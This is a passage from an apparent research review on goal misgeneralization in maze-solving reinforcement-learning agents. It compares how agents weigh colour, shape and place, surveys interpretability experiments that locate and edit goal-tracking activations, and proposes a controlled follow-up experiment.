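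### The parallel with animal conditioning

Brown and Young based their method partly on a theory of how animals learn. In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal learns that a cue, such as a light, predicts an outcome, such as food. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner presented a mathematical model of this process in 1969 and published it in 1972. Fixman, Abati and colleagues (2026), in *PALMS*, a program that simulates such models, write its central equation as

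ΔV_x = α_x β (λ − ΣV).

V_x is how strongly cue x predicts the outcome, α_x is the salience of the cue, β is the salience of the outcome, and λ is the greatest total strength the outcome can support. The sum runs over all the cues present, so they share one prediction error. Once their combined prediction reaches λ, none of them gains more strength.

The latent model reduces to nearly the same equation if S has entries only on its diagonal, so that there is no feature confusion. Writing s_x for the diagonal entry of feature x, its value changes at each step by

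Δv_x = s_x² · τP(1 − P) · (1/τ − Σv).

Here s_x² corresponds to the cue's salience and 1/τ to λ. The middle term corresponds to β, except that it changes as the agent learns.

The shared error explains an effect called blocking, which the psychologist Leon Kamin demonstrated in rats. Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, describe it using a light and a tone. An animal first learns that the light predicts an outcome. If the light and the tone then appear together before the same outcome, the animal learns little about the tone, because the light already predicts the outcome. In the maze, red corresponds to the light and the cross shape to the tone.

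However, blocking in the maze is only partial. In the classic experiment, the light appears alone at first and can acquire the full strength. An agent cannot train on red without a shape, so red shares the strength with the diamond and reaches only 0.80 of the required 1.43. The cross can therefore still gain some strength.

Overshadowing needs no earlier training. If a salient light and a weaker tone appear together from the start, the light gains most of the strength. The first two rows of the pipeline table show the same effect. Red reaches 0.80 when paired with a diamond but only 0.47 when paired with a cross, the more salient shape. The two real agents' preferences for red differed in the same way.

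The theory also suggests an experiment that Brown and Young did not run. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* describes overexpectation, in which two cues that each predict a reward are presented together, followed by the usual reward. Both cues lose strength because together they predicted a larger reward. In the maze model, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross gives the red diamond a value of 1.67, which is above the stopping point of 1.43. A third stage of training on the red diamond should therefore make the agent value it less. Real agents may not do this, because the drop in the simulation comes from the entropy term and not from a reward smaller than predicted.

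Despite this parallel, the Rescorla-Wagner model is not a complete theory of learning in animals or agents. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) point out in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* that the model does not represent time within a trial and cannot explain why an animal is slower to learn about a cue it has often met without reward. Psychologists also disagree about how reliable blocking is. Maes and colleagues failed to reproduce it in 15 experiments, although Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, attributes this to their methods, including the salience of the cues they used. These problems do not weaken the evidence from the maze agents, because Brown and Young measured blocking in them directly, but they are a reason not to assume that blocking occurs in every learner.

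### How well the model predicts

Brown and Young scored each model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed ones. Lower is better, and a perfect prediction scores 0. They compared their model with four altered versions and with a baseline that gives each of the three outcomes a probability of one third. They fitted the models to all the agents in one test, and in another they fitted them only to single-stage agents and used them to predict the two-stage ones.

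| Model | All agents | Two-stage agents, from single-stage fit |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Adds pairs of features, no confusion | 0.161 | 0.201 |
| No feature confusion | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Chance | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Leaving out the first stage makes the predictions clearly worse, which confirms that earlier goals still affect the agents. The right-hand column is a harder test, because the model was fitted without any agents that had a second stage. It still predicted those agents far better than chance, so its account of how a second goal builds on the first applies beyond the data used to fit it.

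The evidence that the model captures order is weaker. The version that ignores order scores 0.153, almost the same as the full model, and when the researchers held out a quarter of the pipelines at a time, the gap of 0.002 was smaller than the standard error of either score. Brown and Young conclude that order accounts for a fairly small part of the variation and that their model may not capture it fully. The experiment's design also limits how much order can matter. Of the 96 two-stage agents without distractors, 48 had goals with no feature in common and eight had the same goal twice. The other 40 had goals that shared exactly one feature, which is where order makes a difference. The gap between the two versions' scores is wider in the right-hand column, where every test agent had two stages.

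A model that values each object as the sum of its colour and its shape can score no lower than 0.125, even if the feature values are fitted directly to each agent's choices. The latent model covers 89% of the distance from chance to that limit. Giving each agent a separate value for every object lowers the limit to 0.092, so some agents apparently respond to particular combinations, such as "red and a cross", as well as to the separate features.

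The version with pairs of features allows for such combinations. It does worse than the full model, but it also lacks feature confusion, which Brown and Young removed to limit the number of settings. It scores 0.161, which is better than the 0.177 of the other version without feature confusion. Combinations therefore seem to help, and a model with both combinations and feature confusion might do better still.

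The full model identifies the favoured object in 87.7% of pairs, again excluding near-ties. Accuracy falls to 79.0% when Brown and Young remove the episodes in which the agent reached neither object and rescale the other two outcomes. Part of the model's success therefore comes from predicting how often agents reach either object. Chance would be about 50% on both measures.

### Twelve starting networks

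All the agents used the same convolutional network and the same algorithm, PPO, in one kind of maze. Brown and Young expect the strength of each feature to depend on the network, and suggest testing other algorithms, other tasks and pipelines with more than two stages. The method could be applied to a different network, but the numbers in S would probably change.

Brown and Young also trained each pipeline with only one seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing the seed alone can reverse an agent's preference. Brown and Young argue that their many combinations of goals work much like repeated runs, since each feature appears in many pipelines. This is reasonable for broad averages, such as the persistence of early goals, but it gives less support to the examples based on single agents, including the red-diamond agent that preferred red.

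The two-stage agents are also not fully independent of one another. All 96 without distractors began as copies of the same twelve networks and were then trained further. If the original red-diamond agent was, by chance, unusually sensitive to red, its eight copies started their second stage with the same bias.

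## Inside the network: which activations track the goal

A conflict test shows which object an agent reaches, but not how its network turns the picture into a move. Researchers can study this directly by reading every number the network computes. They can also change one of those numbers and see whether the network picks a different move. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, did both with one of the cheese-seeking agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The agent's network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. During training, the cheese lay somewhere in the top right 5 by 5 squares, so position was a good but imperfect guide to the cheese.

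### Cheese or corner, maze by maze

Mini and colleagues first studied the agent's behaviour. They ran it in 10,000 new mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the training region and the agent had to choose between the routes to the cheese and to the corner. They call the square where these routes split the decision square.

The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, whereas agents trained with the cheese in a region of size 1 or 2 did not pursue cheese outside the top right. In some mazes, the agent went to neither the cheese nor the corner.

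Always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression, which turns measurements of a maze into a probability, was right 82.4% of the time on mazes it had not been fitted to. That removes nearly two fifths of the wrong guesses. It used three distances, and the agent was less likely to reach the cheese as any of them grew:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
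- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. Leaving it out lowers accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the other two lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. The agent responds to the cheese, but more readily when the cheese is near where it used to be.

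Mini and colleagues also conclude that the agent is drawn to cheese that looks close. This would be odd for an agent trained only on reward, because the delay before the reward depends on the number of steps, not the straight-line distance. The evidence is weak. The number of steps and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese are strongly correlated (0.89), so their effects are hard to separate. When they repeated the regression on 13 networks trained with different cheese regions, the number of steps and the distance from cheese to corner always had the expected effect. The straight-line distance from the decision square had no effect in three networks and the opposite effect in one.

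The team describes the agent as pursuing several goals, depending on the context. The regression shows that the agent's choices are not random, but it cannot distinguish an agent with two goals from an agent that uses two cues to find one goal. A single rule that weighs the pull of the cheese against the pull of the corner would make the choices just as predictable.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

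A layer about halfway through the network produces 128 channels, which are maps of filter responses, not the three colour channels of the input. Each channel is a 16 by 16 grid of numbers called activations, so the layer has 32,768 activations in all. Each position in the grid corresponds to a position in the maze, at slightly lower resolution.

Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around a maze and watched the maps. In channel 55, the positive values moved with the cheese. By eye they found 11 channels that did this. A channel can follow the cheese without affecting the agent's moves, however, so they tested the effect by swapping activations between mazes:

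1. Run the network on maze A and note its most likely move at the decision square.
2. Run it on maze B and record the values of the 11 channels.
3. Run it on maze A again, overwriting the 11 channels with the values from maze B and leaving the other 117 alone.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the most likely move has changed.

If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the swap should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, even if their walls differ. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the preferred move in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it was elsewhere.

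The 11% means that the channels also carry some other information. The 40% is more impressive than it looks, because moving the cheese often leaves the right move unchanged. The result was weaker when averaged over every open square in 30 mazes. The swap shifted the action probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese position was random and by 0.88% when it was the same. For 11 other channels picked at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. Averaging dilutes the effect, because most squares in a maze are corridors with one sensible way forward. Even so, the team had expected a larger gap. They suspect that the channels they picked strongly influence the agent's moves in general.

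### Redirecting the mouse with one activation

Mini and colleagues then gave the network a false cheese position. They set the activation in channel 55 that corresponded to a chosen maze square to +5.5, without changing the other 32,767 activations. The mouse often walked to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

To measure this across whole mazes, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the direct route. Using this mean makes long and short routes comparable. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 for the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 for a smaller edit to all 11 channels. These scores are averages per move, not success rates. A mouse that makes each correct move with probability 0.647 has only about a 1% chance of making ten in a row, although it may still arrive after a detour.

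The edit worked better for squares near the route to the top right corner than for squares far from it. The agent also tends to ignore real cheese on distant squares, so a failure there does not mean that the edit was a poor imitation of cheese. But when compared on the same squares, real cheese attracted the agent more strongly than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other mechanisms for finding cheese, beyond the 11 channels.

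That is likely, but the gap could have another cause. Everything the later layers receive passes through this layer, so any missing information about the cheese must be somewhere in its 128 channels. It could be in the other 117, perhaps spread too thinly to notice by eye. It could also be in the 11 channels themselves, since real cheese produces a whole pattern of values and the edit changes only one number in each map. Swapping in all 11 maps from a maze with real cheese on the target square, and scoring the result in the same way, would help to separate these explanations.

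The team also changed all 128 channels at once. They recorded the activations at the mouse's starting square, with and without the cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting it throughout the maze made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese, and the mouse often behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Random numbers of similar size made the agent's behaviour incoherent instead, according to the team's forum write-up, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. A cheese vector from one maze also worked in others if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze.

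Adding a similar vector for the corner, made by opening a path to the extreme top right, drew the mouse towards the corner. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects, which suggests that the network represents object and place at least partly separately at this point. However, adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner vector did not make it avoid the corner.

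### Where the corner takes over

Channel 55 tracks the cheese all over the maze, but the agent often ignores cheese far from the corner. In the swaps, activations from a maze with cheese near the corner drew the mouse to that spot, but activations from a maze with cheese far away often left it heading for the corner. The network therefore has information about distant cheese halfway through, but later layers often don't use it.

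The forum post *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examines the last convolutional layer of the same network, where several channels correspond to directions. The mouse nearly always goes up when the activations of channel 121 have a large sum, and right when those of channel 73 do. These channels reliably point towards the cheese when it is in its training region, but often point to the corner when it is elsewhere. In a sample of mazes where channel 73 was high at the decision square, the route to the right led to the cheese in about a third of cases and to the corner in the rest.

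Untrained weights in the dense layer may partly explain why agents ignore objects in unfamiliar places, but the direction channels come before that layer and are already biased towards the corner. At least part of the preference for place must therefore arise in the convolutional layers between channel 55 and the direction channels.

The post's author also set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, and the share of mazes in which the mouse found it rose from 40% to 52%. The channel clearly affects behaviour, but the test is weaker evidence about goals. A mouse that starts in the bottom left rarely needs to go up to reach the bottom right, so weakening any tendency to go up would help it, even if that tendency had nothing to do with the top right corner.

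### Networks with several targets

The maze agent had only one object to find. A later study used Heist, another of Cobbe and colleagues' sixteen environments. In Heist, the agent collects blue, green and red keys in that order, opens the matching locks and takes a gem. The researchers trained a smaller network with five convolutional layers, then walked the agent along the same corridor several times with a different object at the end each time.

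The same channels responded to all four objects. Their average activations along the walk rose and fell almost in parallel from one object to another, with correlations above 0.93, and differed mainly in how high or low they were.

This made the agent easy to redirect. In a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm, it went to the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the last convolutional layer sent it to the green key 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key, but only 52% of the time. The researchers could not predict which offset would lead to which object.

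Maps of single channels suggest why the offsets work. Strongly negative values mark the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit, and they rise towards zero when it collects the object there. Raising every activation therefore makes the network's state resemble its state later in the game, when the blue key is gone. When the researchers set the activations in three arms to zero, the agent always went to the fourth. Zeroing a suitable set of 13 channels in an arm kept the agent out of it whichever object was there, so these channels control where the agent goes rather than which object it seeks. The zeroing experiments are stronger evidence than the offsets, because zero is a normal value for these activations. Most of the results come from a single trained network, and one trained from another seed might be organised differently.

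The researchers also trained probes, small classifiers that predict a fact from a layer's activations. A probe identified the current target with 99% accuracy late in the convolutional layers, but with 77% accuracy in the second-to-last layer. In the CoinRun experiment, a helper policy could not find the coin in an agent's second-to-last layer. If CoinRun agents lose information in the same way, the coin may have been easier to find earlier in the network.

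A successful probe shows only that information is present. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave a language model a text map of a maze and asked it to walk to a goal square. Their probes placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average, even in 15 by 15 grids. But replacing activations in one layer, at the points where the probes had read them, did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations in all layers at once.

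Probes can also pick up the wrong activations. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto target squares. Its network stores planned routes in channels that correspond to directions, and extends them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Editing the agent's planned path made it take a different move 53% of the time when the researchers edited the channels directly, but only 21% of the time when they used a probe for the same information. The probes had given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. But probes worked nearly as well as direct edits for the movement of boxes (82% against 86%), and in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) edits based on probes changed a Sokoban agent's behaviour over whole episodes.

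### Why saliency maps are weak evidence

Before researchers edited activations, they often explained agents with saliency maps, which colour each part of an image by how strongly it affects the network's output. (So far, this report has used "salience" differently, to refer to what drives learning.) The critic's attribution maps in the CoinRun study are one example.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed 11 papers that used such maps to explain game-playing agents. They found 46 claims about what the agents were doing, and further experiments supported only three of them. They then tested some typical claims by changing the game.

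In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and skilled agents often open a tunnel through the wall. The tunnel is bright on saliency maps, but it faded when the whole wall moved left and grew brighter when the wall moved right. If the agent were aiming at the tunnel, the brightness should not have depended on the tunnel's position. In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was bright throughout. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, reset it, made it count down or replaced it with random numbers. The agent played worse by differing amounts but the maps hardly changed, so an agent's behaviour can change a good deal without a matching change in its saliency map.

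Saliency maps are also poorly suited to telling cues apart, because the colour, shape and position of a piece of cheese all belong to the same few pixels. One would expect a bright patch there whichever of the three the agent followed.

The maps are still useful for suggesting experiments. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used them to find the features that a CoinRun agent relied on, then edited the network to remove the feature for buzzsaws. The share of levels in which a buzzsaw killed the agent rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other deaths stayed about the same, so the feature did help the agent avoid buzzsaws. When they instead made buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, the share was 32.20%. The edit had removed well under half of the agent's ability to detect buzzsaws, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them, as the maze agent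 probably has other ways of finding cheese.

Hilton and colleagues also suggest why the maps sometimes show an object with the wrong sign. Suppose the critic's estimate should rise by 2% when the end of a level comes into view, and the end always has a coin and a long wall. The network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both give the right estimate in every training level, but in the second case the map shows the wall as unfavourable.

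### What triggers the cheese channels

Mini and colleagues identified 11 channels that track the cheese, but did not show which of its visible properties they respond to. Their tests moved the cheese without changing its appearance, so the channels might respond to its colour, its shape or both.

Shape is an unlikely trigger in this network because the images are so small. The game pads smaller mazes to the size of the largest, so the cheese is always less than three pixels wide in the agent's image. Hilton and colleagues think their CoinRun agent, which received equally small images, recognised objects by small configurations of coloured pixels. A curved yellow-brown shape in the background, misidentified as a coin, once raised the critic's estimate of success from 95% to 98%. The shape resembled a coin in both colour and outline, so the error does not show which property mattered.

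Taufeeque and colleagues traced the path channels of their Sokoban agent back to the colours of the image. The first two layers of that network only multiply and add, so the researchers could merge them with the filters that follow into a single 9-by-9-pixel filter and read its red, green and blue weights. The maze network has non-linear steps between the image and the cheese channels, so no single filter describes what those channels detect. Finding out would require an experiment that shows the network different objects.

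Agents trained on the yellow line in the mazes that Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt would be good subjects, because the squares there are large enough to show shape. A researcher could move the yellow line around to find the channels that follow it, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese, and then put other objects on the same square without changing the walls. On a black background, four possible triggers predict different responses:

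| What triggers the channel | Yellow gem | Green line | Red line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow (red and green together) | strong | weak | weak |
| A line of any colour | weak | strong | strong |
| Anything bright in green | strong | strong | weak |
| A line that is bright in green | weak | strong | weak |

The next step would be to swap the activations produced by each object into an otherwise empty maze and see whether the agent walks to the square where they were inserted. Without the swap, the researcher would know what the channels detect but not whether the agent acts on it. The test would need many seeds, since agents trained in the same way can rely on different colour channels. Brown and Young's mazes would allow a larger version with 24 objects.

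The same method could help investigate why agents trained on a red line split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain. If the agents that chose the gem had learned to look for something with high red and low green values, the channels that track their goal should respond strongly to a red line and only weakly to a yellow one.

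## Why one maze finds colour and another finds shape

Most of the agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained on a yellow line went to a yellow gem rather than a red line. Brown and Young's agents usually relied more on shape than colour, especially when the goal was a cross. Both studies trained convolutional networks with PPO in small mazes with randomly placed goals, so the disagreement probably comes from smaller differences between their designs. The table compares the two designs with the original yellow-line test.

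| | Langosco and colleagues | Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Brown and Young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's view | Whole maze, 64 × 64 pixels | Whole maze, 64 × 64 pixels | Whole maze, 128 × 128 pixels |
| Object size | 1–4 pixels, line often missing | Fits a 13-pixel square | Fits a 16-pixel square |
| Goal colour | Yellow (red and green channels) | Yellow, red or white | Red, blue or black |
| Walls and background | Textured background | Textured, black or grey background | Black walls, lighter floor |
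| Network | Impala, 15 convolutional layers | Impala | 3 convolutional layers |
| Seeds per setting | Several | 100 to 512 | 1 |
| Scoring | Object reached first, 102 runs | Object reached first, 1,000 levels | Elo scores averaged by feature |
| Winning cue | Colour | Colour against a red line, mixed against a green one | Usually shape |

The designs differ in almost every row, so comparing them can suggest a cause but not isolate it. Better evidence comes from the few cases where researchers changed something within one study.

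### Direct choices and averages

Differences in scoring could explain part of the disagreement. Ramanauskas and Şimşek made each agent choose between an object with the goal's shape and an object with the goal's colour. Brown and Young based their conclusion about shape on average scores for each feature, which also reflect choices in which the other object had nothing in common with the goal.

Brown and Young's published data contain direct choices between colour and shape. In 15 of the 276 pairs for each single-stage agent, one option has the goal's shape in a new colour and the other has the goal's colour in a new shape. That makes 180 conflict tests across the twelve agents, but the paper does not report them separately.

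The fitted model can estimate how agents would choose between a goal's shape and its colour. For each of the eight red and blue goals, consider three tests, each pairing an object that has the goal's shape but the other of these two colours with one that has the goal's colour but a different training shape. With the published settings, including the starting value, the model predicts that agents would favour shape in 17 of these 24 tests, though a few are nearly even. Five of the seven exceptions involve agents trained on a diamond. The model is sometimes wrong about which object an agent favours, but its predictions suggest that agents would also choose shape in most direct tests in these mazes, by a smaller margin than the results for the cross alone would imply.

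### Object size

The tiny objects in the original mazes are unlikely to explain the agents' whole preference for colour. An agent cannot use shape if the object is only one or two pixels wide, but when Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the mazes so that the agent could see the shapes, most of the first 100 agents still strongly preferred the gem to the red line. The rebuilt mazes also differed in their colours, size and dead ends, so this result does not isolate the effect of object size.

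Size explains even less of the difference between the rebuilt mazes, whose squares are about 13 pixels wide, and Brown and Young's, whose squares are exactly 16. Whether an object looks the same in every square may matter more. The rebuilt mazes divide 64 pixels among five squares, or 12.8 pixels each, so the same line falls on the pixel grid slightly differently from one square to the next. In Brown and Young's network, the first layer's filters move across the image in steps of 4 pixels and the second layer's in effective steps of 8. Both numbers divide 16, so a cross produces the same responses in every square, apart from the influence of whatever is next to it, and the network can recognise the cross with one fixed template.

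This is an inference from the two designs. Making the squares 15 pixels wide would test it, because the cross would then be at a different offset relative to the filters in each square.

### Yellow, red and the colour of the floor

In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's study, repainting the test line from red to green reversed many agents' choices, so colour encoding clearly matters there. But the number of colour channels an object occupies does not explain why their results disagree with Brown and Young's. On a black background, a yellow line repainted red stays visible in one of its two channels, while a red cross repainted blue disappears from its only channel. If only the number of channels mattered, shape should have done worse in Brown and Young's mazes.

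The floor's colour could reverse this prediction. Brown and Young use black walls and some black goals, so the floor must be lighter. If it is white (255 in all three channels), the crosses differ from it as follows.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | same as floor | dark | dark |
| Blue cross | dark | dark | same as floor |
| Black cross | dark | dark | dark |

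In the green channel, all three appear as identical dark crosses. An agent that learned to find a red cross through that channel would find a blue one just as easily. It would also need to use shape to tell the cross from the walls, which are dark in that channel too. The network can't tell from any single channel that the cross is red, so it has to compare at least two. On a black floor, a bright patch in the red channel is enough to identify a red cross.

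A light floor should therefore help agents that follow shape, and a dark floor should help agents that follow colour. Nobody has tested this by changing only the floor. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained some agents on grey backgrounds, where every line appears in all three channels, but many of those agents lost capability in the tests. Training Brown and Young's agents on a black floor with white walls would be a more direct test.

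### Black goals and solid shapes

A feature can be a poor cue because it predicts reward badly or because it is hard for the network to extract from the image. Brown and Young's mazes probably contain an example of each.

Black is a poor predictor of reward because a maze has about a dozen black wall squares and at most one black goal. Agents trained on black goals relied on shape instead.

Black goals lower the average score for colour, but they do not explain all of shape's advantage. The 24 conflict tests calculated from the fitted model include no black objects, and shape still outweighs colour in most of them.

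When the goal is a red diamond, the diamond shape marks the goal in every level, just as the cross shape does for a red cross, but in the fitted model the diamond is by far the weakest of the four training shapes. Since all four predict reward equally well, the difference must come from how easily the network detects them or learns to act on them. The cross, plus and ring are thin strokes with floor showing between or inside them, whereas the diamond is solid, like a wall square. That resemblance might make the diamond harder to detect, although Brown and Young did not test this.

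The goal's shape can therefore determine which cue agents follow. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained agents only on lines, so their study cannot show how much the result depends on that shape. A diagonal line is half of a cross, so the line was probably not hard to detect once it was large enough.

### What image classifiers show

Brown and Young attribute the strength of shape as a cue to the inductive biases of convolutional networks. But the Impala network is also convolutional, so a general bias towards shape cannot explain why its agents chose the gem. The Impala filters are also wide enough to take in a whole object. After the network's first block of layers, each response depends on a patch about 21 pixels wide, compared with 20 pixels in the second layer of Brown and Young's network. Neither maze study trained both networks on the same task, so other differences between them could still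 matter.

The two classifier studies that Brown and Young cite also give little support for a built-in preference for shape. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested Inception, a classifier trained to name objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They gave it a picture of an object and two matches, one with the same shape and one with the same colour. They counted the match whose activations were more similar to those of the original object as Inception's choice. It chose the shape match 68% of the time on one set of pictures and 97% on another.

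That preference developed during training. Across 15 seeds, the average rose from 45% at the start to 63% at the end on the first set, and from 59% to 96% on the second. Ritter and colleagues attribute it partly to how ImageNet labels objects and partly to the network. The strength of the preference varied between seeds, even though their classification accuracy was nearly identical.

In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, Feinman and Lake (2018) taught a small convolutional network names for coloured, textured objects, where each name depended only on shape. Six examples from each of eight categories were enough for the network to match new objects mainly by shape. When the names depended on colour instead, the network learned to match by colour, and needed less data. Before any training, the network chose the colour match 42% of the time, the shape match 38% and the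 texture match 20%.

Even these starting preferences depended on how the researchers encoded the picture. Feinman and Lake put texture in a separate fourth channel because an untrained network already favoured shape when they drew the texture into the colour channels. Colour was still quicker to learn in their pictures, which had white backgrounds, so a white floor probably doesn't fully explain the shape preference in Brown and Young's mazes.

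Unlike ImageNet labels or names based on shape, the maze reward gives an agent no reason to favour shape over colour. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) studied a case closer to the maze in *What shapes feature representations?*. They trained two standard networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on pictures in which two features predicted the label equally well. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's activations to see how much information about each feature remained.

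Colour was the easiest to recover, followed by shape and then texture. The same order held in untrained networks, where the linear classifier could recover colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer. Training on colour and shape together made shape harder to recover from some layers of AlexNet than before training. These results measure what a network represents, and a network may not use all of that information in its decisions.

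*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* measured the decisions themselves and also found that the networks relied on colour over other cues in simple drawn figures. Its explanation is that colour has a shorter description than shape, so many more settings of the network's weights produce a classifier that uses colour. When the researchers removed colour as a useful cue, the networks relied on the size of the figure instead.

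When the labels favour neither cue, classifiers usually favour colour, so Brown and Young's result is the more surprising of the two. It may have arisen because shape was unusually easy to recognise in their mazes. Hermann and Lampinen rotated each shape by up to 45 degrees and placed it at a random spot in the picture, so their networks had to recognise many versions of it. Brown and Young's crosses were always the same size and orientation, and always lined up with the filters in the same way.

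A later study, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), weakens this explanation a little. It used ten colours, textures and shapes, as Hermann and Lampinen had, but did not rotate the shapes. According to its appendix, leaving them unrotated probably makes classification slightly easier but is not expected to change the results substantially.

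The comparison with classifiers is also limited, because a classifier has to tell several colours or shapes apart to give the right label. A maze agent trained on one goal only has to tell that goal apart from the walls, the floor and itself, so it may never learn the difference between a cross and a ring.

### When an easy cue predicts less well

In most of these experiments colour and shape predict the label or the reward equally well, so any preference reflects how easily a network can learn each cue. Hermann and Lampinen also varied how well a cue predicts the label. They gave a network 32-digit binary strings, with an easy feature in the first half and a hard one in the second. A single layer can extract the easy feature, but the hard one depends on whether exactly one of two conditions holds, which takes at least one more layer to compute.

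The hard feature matched the label in 90% of examples, while the easy feature's match rate varied from 50% to 100%. In some cases the network suppressed the hard feature in favour of an easy one that predicted the label less well. A network can therefore rely on one cue even when another would give more correct answers.

Similarly, agents in the corner maze that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built still went to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere in 1% of levels, which made the corner a slightly worse guide to reward than the cheese. The cheese had its own input channel, so the agents probably had trouble learning to respond to it at unfamiliar squares rather than detecting it.

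The maze studies have not varied the reliability of colour and shape in the same gradual way. Brown and Young came closest with their distractors, but they kept each one for a whole stage of training. A finer test would be to put a red ring beside the red cross in only 1%, 10% or 50% of levels and find the point at which agents switch from colour to shape.

### A maze that crosses colour, shape and place

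None of the three designs in the comparison table tests colour, shape and place together. An agent could be trained on mazes where all the cues agree, then tested on every combination in which they disagree, following Scimeca and colleagues' method for classifiers. The training goal could be a red cross that is always in the top right corner. Using cyan as the unfamiliar colour and a ring as the unfamiliar shape would give six conflict tests.

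| Cues in conflict | Away from the corner | In the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Colour against shape | Red ring and cyan cross | Nothing |
| Colour against place | Red ring | Cyan ring |
| Shape against place | Cyan cross | Cyan ring |
| Colour and shape against place | Red cross | Cyan ring |
| Colour and place against shape | Cyan cross | Red ring |
| Shape and place against colour | Red ring | Cyan cross |

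In the colour-against-shape test, an agent that relies on position may walk to the empty corner. The program should record that visit as a separate outcome and let the episode continue.

Such visits could be common, because an agent trained with the red cross always in the corner may learn only the place. If so, the test would provide no evidence about colour and shape. The experiment should therefore include other groups of agents trained with the cross elsewhere in, say, 1%, 3% or 10% of levels. Colour and shape would still predict reward equally well, but place would become less reliable.

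#### Making both objects equally visible

Red and cyan are complementary colours, so they contrast almost equally with a mid-grey floor in every colour channel. If the floor has a value of 128, pure red differs from it by +127, −128 and −128 in the red, green and blue channels, and cyan differs by −128, +127 and +127. The two colours also differ from each other in every channel. Red and blue would not work as well, because they have the same value in the green channel.

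Black walls and a white agent would also contrast equally with the floor. The cross and the ring should cover the same number of pixels, and the program should draw the maze directly at the agent's resolution so that nothing disappears when the picture shrinks. Since Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents often lost capability on grey backgrounds, a small trial should come first.

#### Distance, accidental contact and single objects

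In every test level, the agent should start the same number of steps from both objects. In the colour-against-shape test, each maze can also appear twice with the objects swapped, which cancels any advantage of one location. The tests that involve place cannot use this swap, because one object has to stay in the corner.

An invisible object shows how often agents touch something by accident. The rate needs a separate measurement for each location, because an agent on its way to the corner may step on an object in the middle of the maze but will rarely cross the corner on its way to the middle. Let q be the share of levels in which the agent reaches object A first. Let b_A be the chance of touching A by accident on the way to B, and b_B the chance of touching B on the way to A. If p is the share of levels in which the agent was actually heading for A, then

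q = p(1 − b_B) + (1 − p)b_A, so p = (q − b_A) / (1 − b_A − b_B).

Suppose A is in the middle with b_A = 0.20, and B is in the corner with b_B = 0.02. If the agent reaches A first in 55% of levels, then p, the share of levels in which it was heading for A, is 0.35/0.78, or about 45%. The agent reached A first in most levels even though it was heading for B more often. The formula assumes that the agent always heads for one of the two objects.

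Each of the four objects should also appear alone, away from the corner. These trials would show whether the agent seeks an object or chooses it only to avoid the other one. A maze with no objects would show how often the agent goes to the corner anyway.

#### How many agents to train

If agents trained on the red cross follow shape rather than colour, this could simply mean that crosses are easy to detect. To rule this out, researchers would need to train separate groups on all four combinations of colour and shape. Repeating this for two opposite corners gives eight groups.

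The number of seeds depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. Suppose 40% of agents in one group follow shape and 60% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.2² ≈ 94 agents.

A hundred seeds per group would be reasonable, for a total of 800 agents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek needed 40 minutes to train each agent in their 5-by-5 mazes. At that rate, training all 800 would take about 22 days on one graphics processor. Each additional setting for how often the cross leaves the corner would take about another 22 days.

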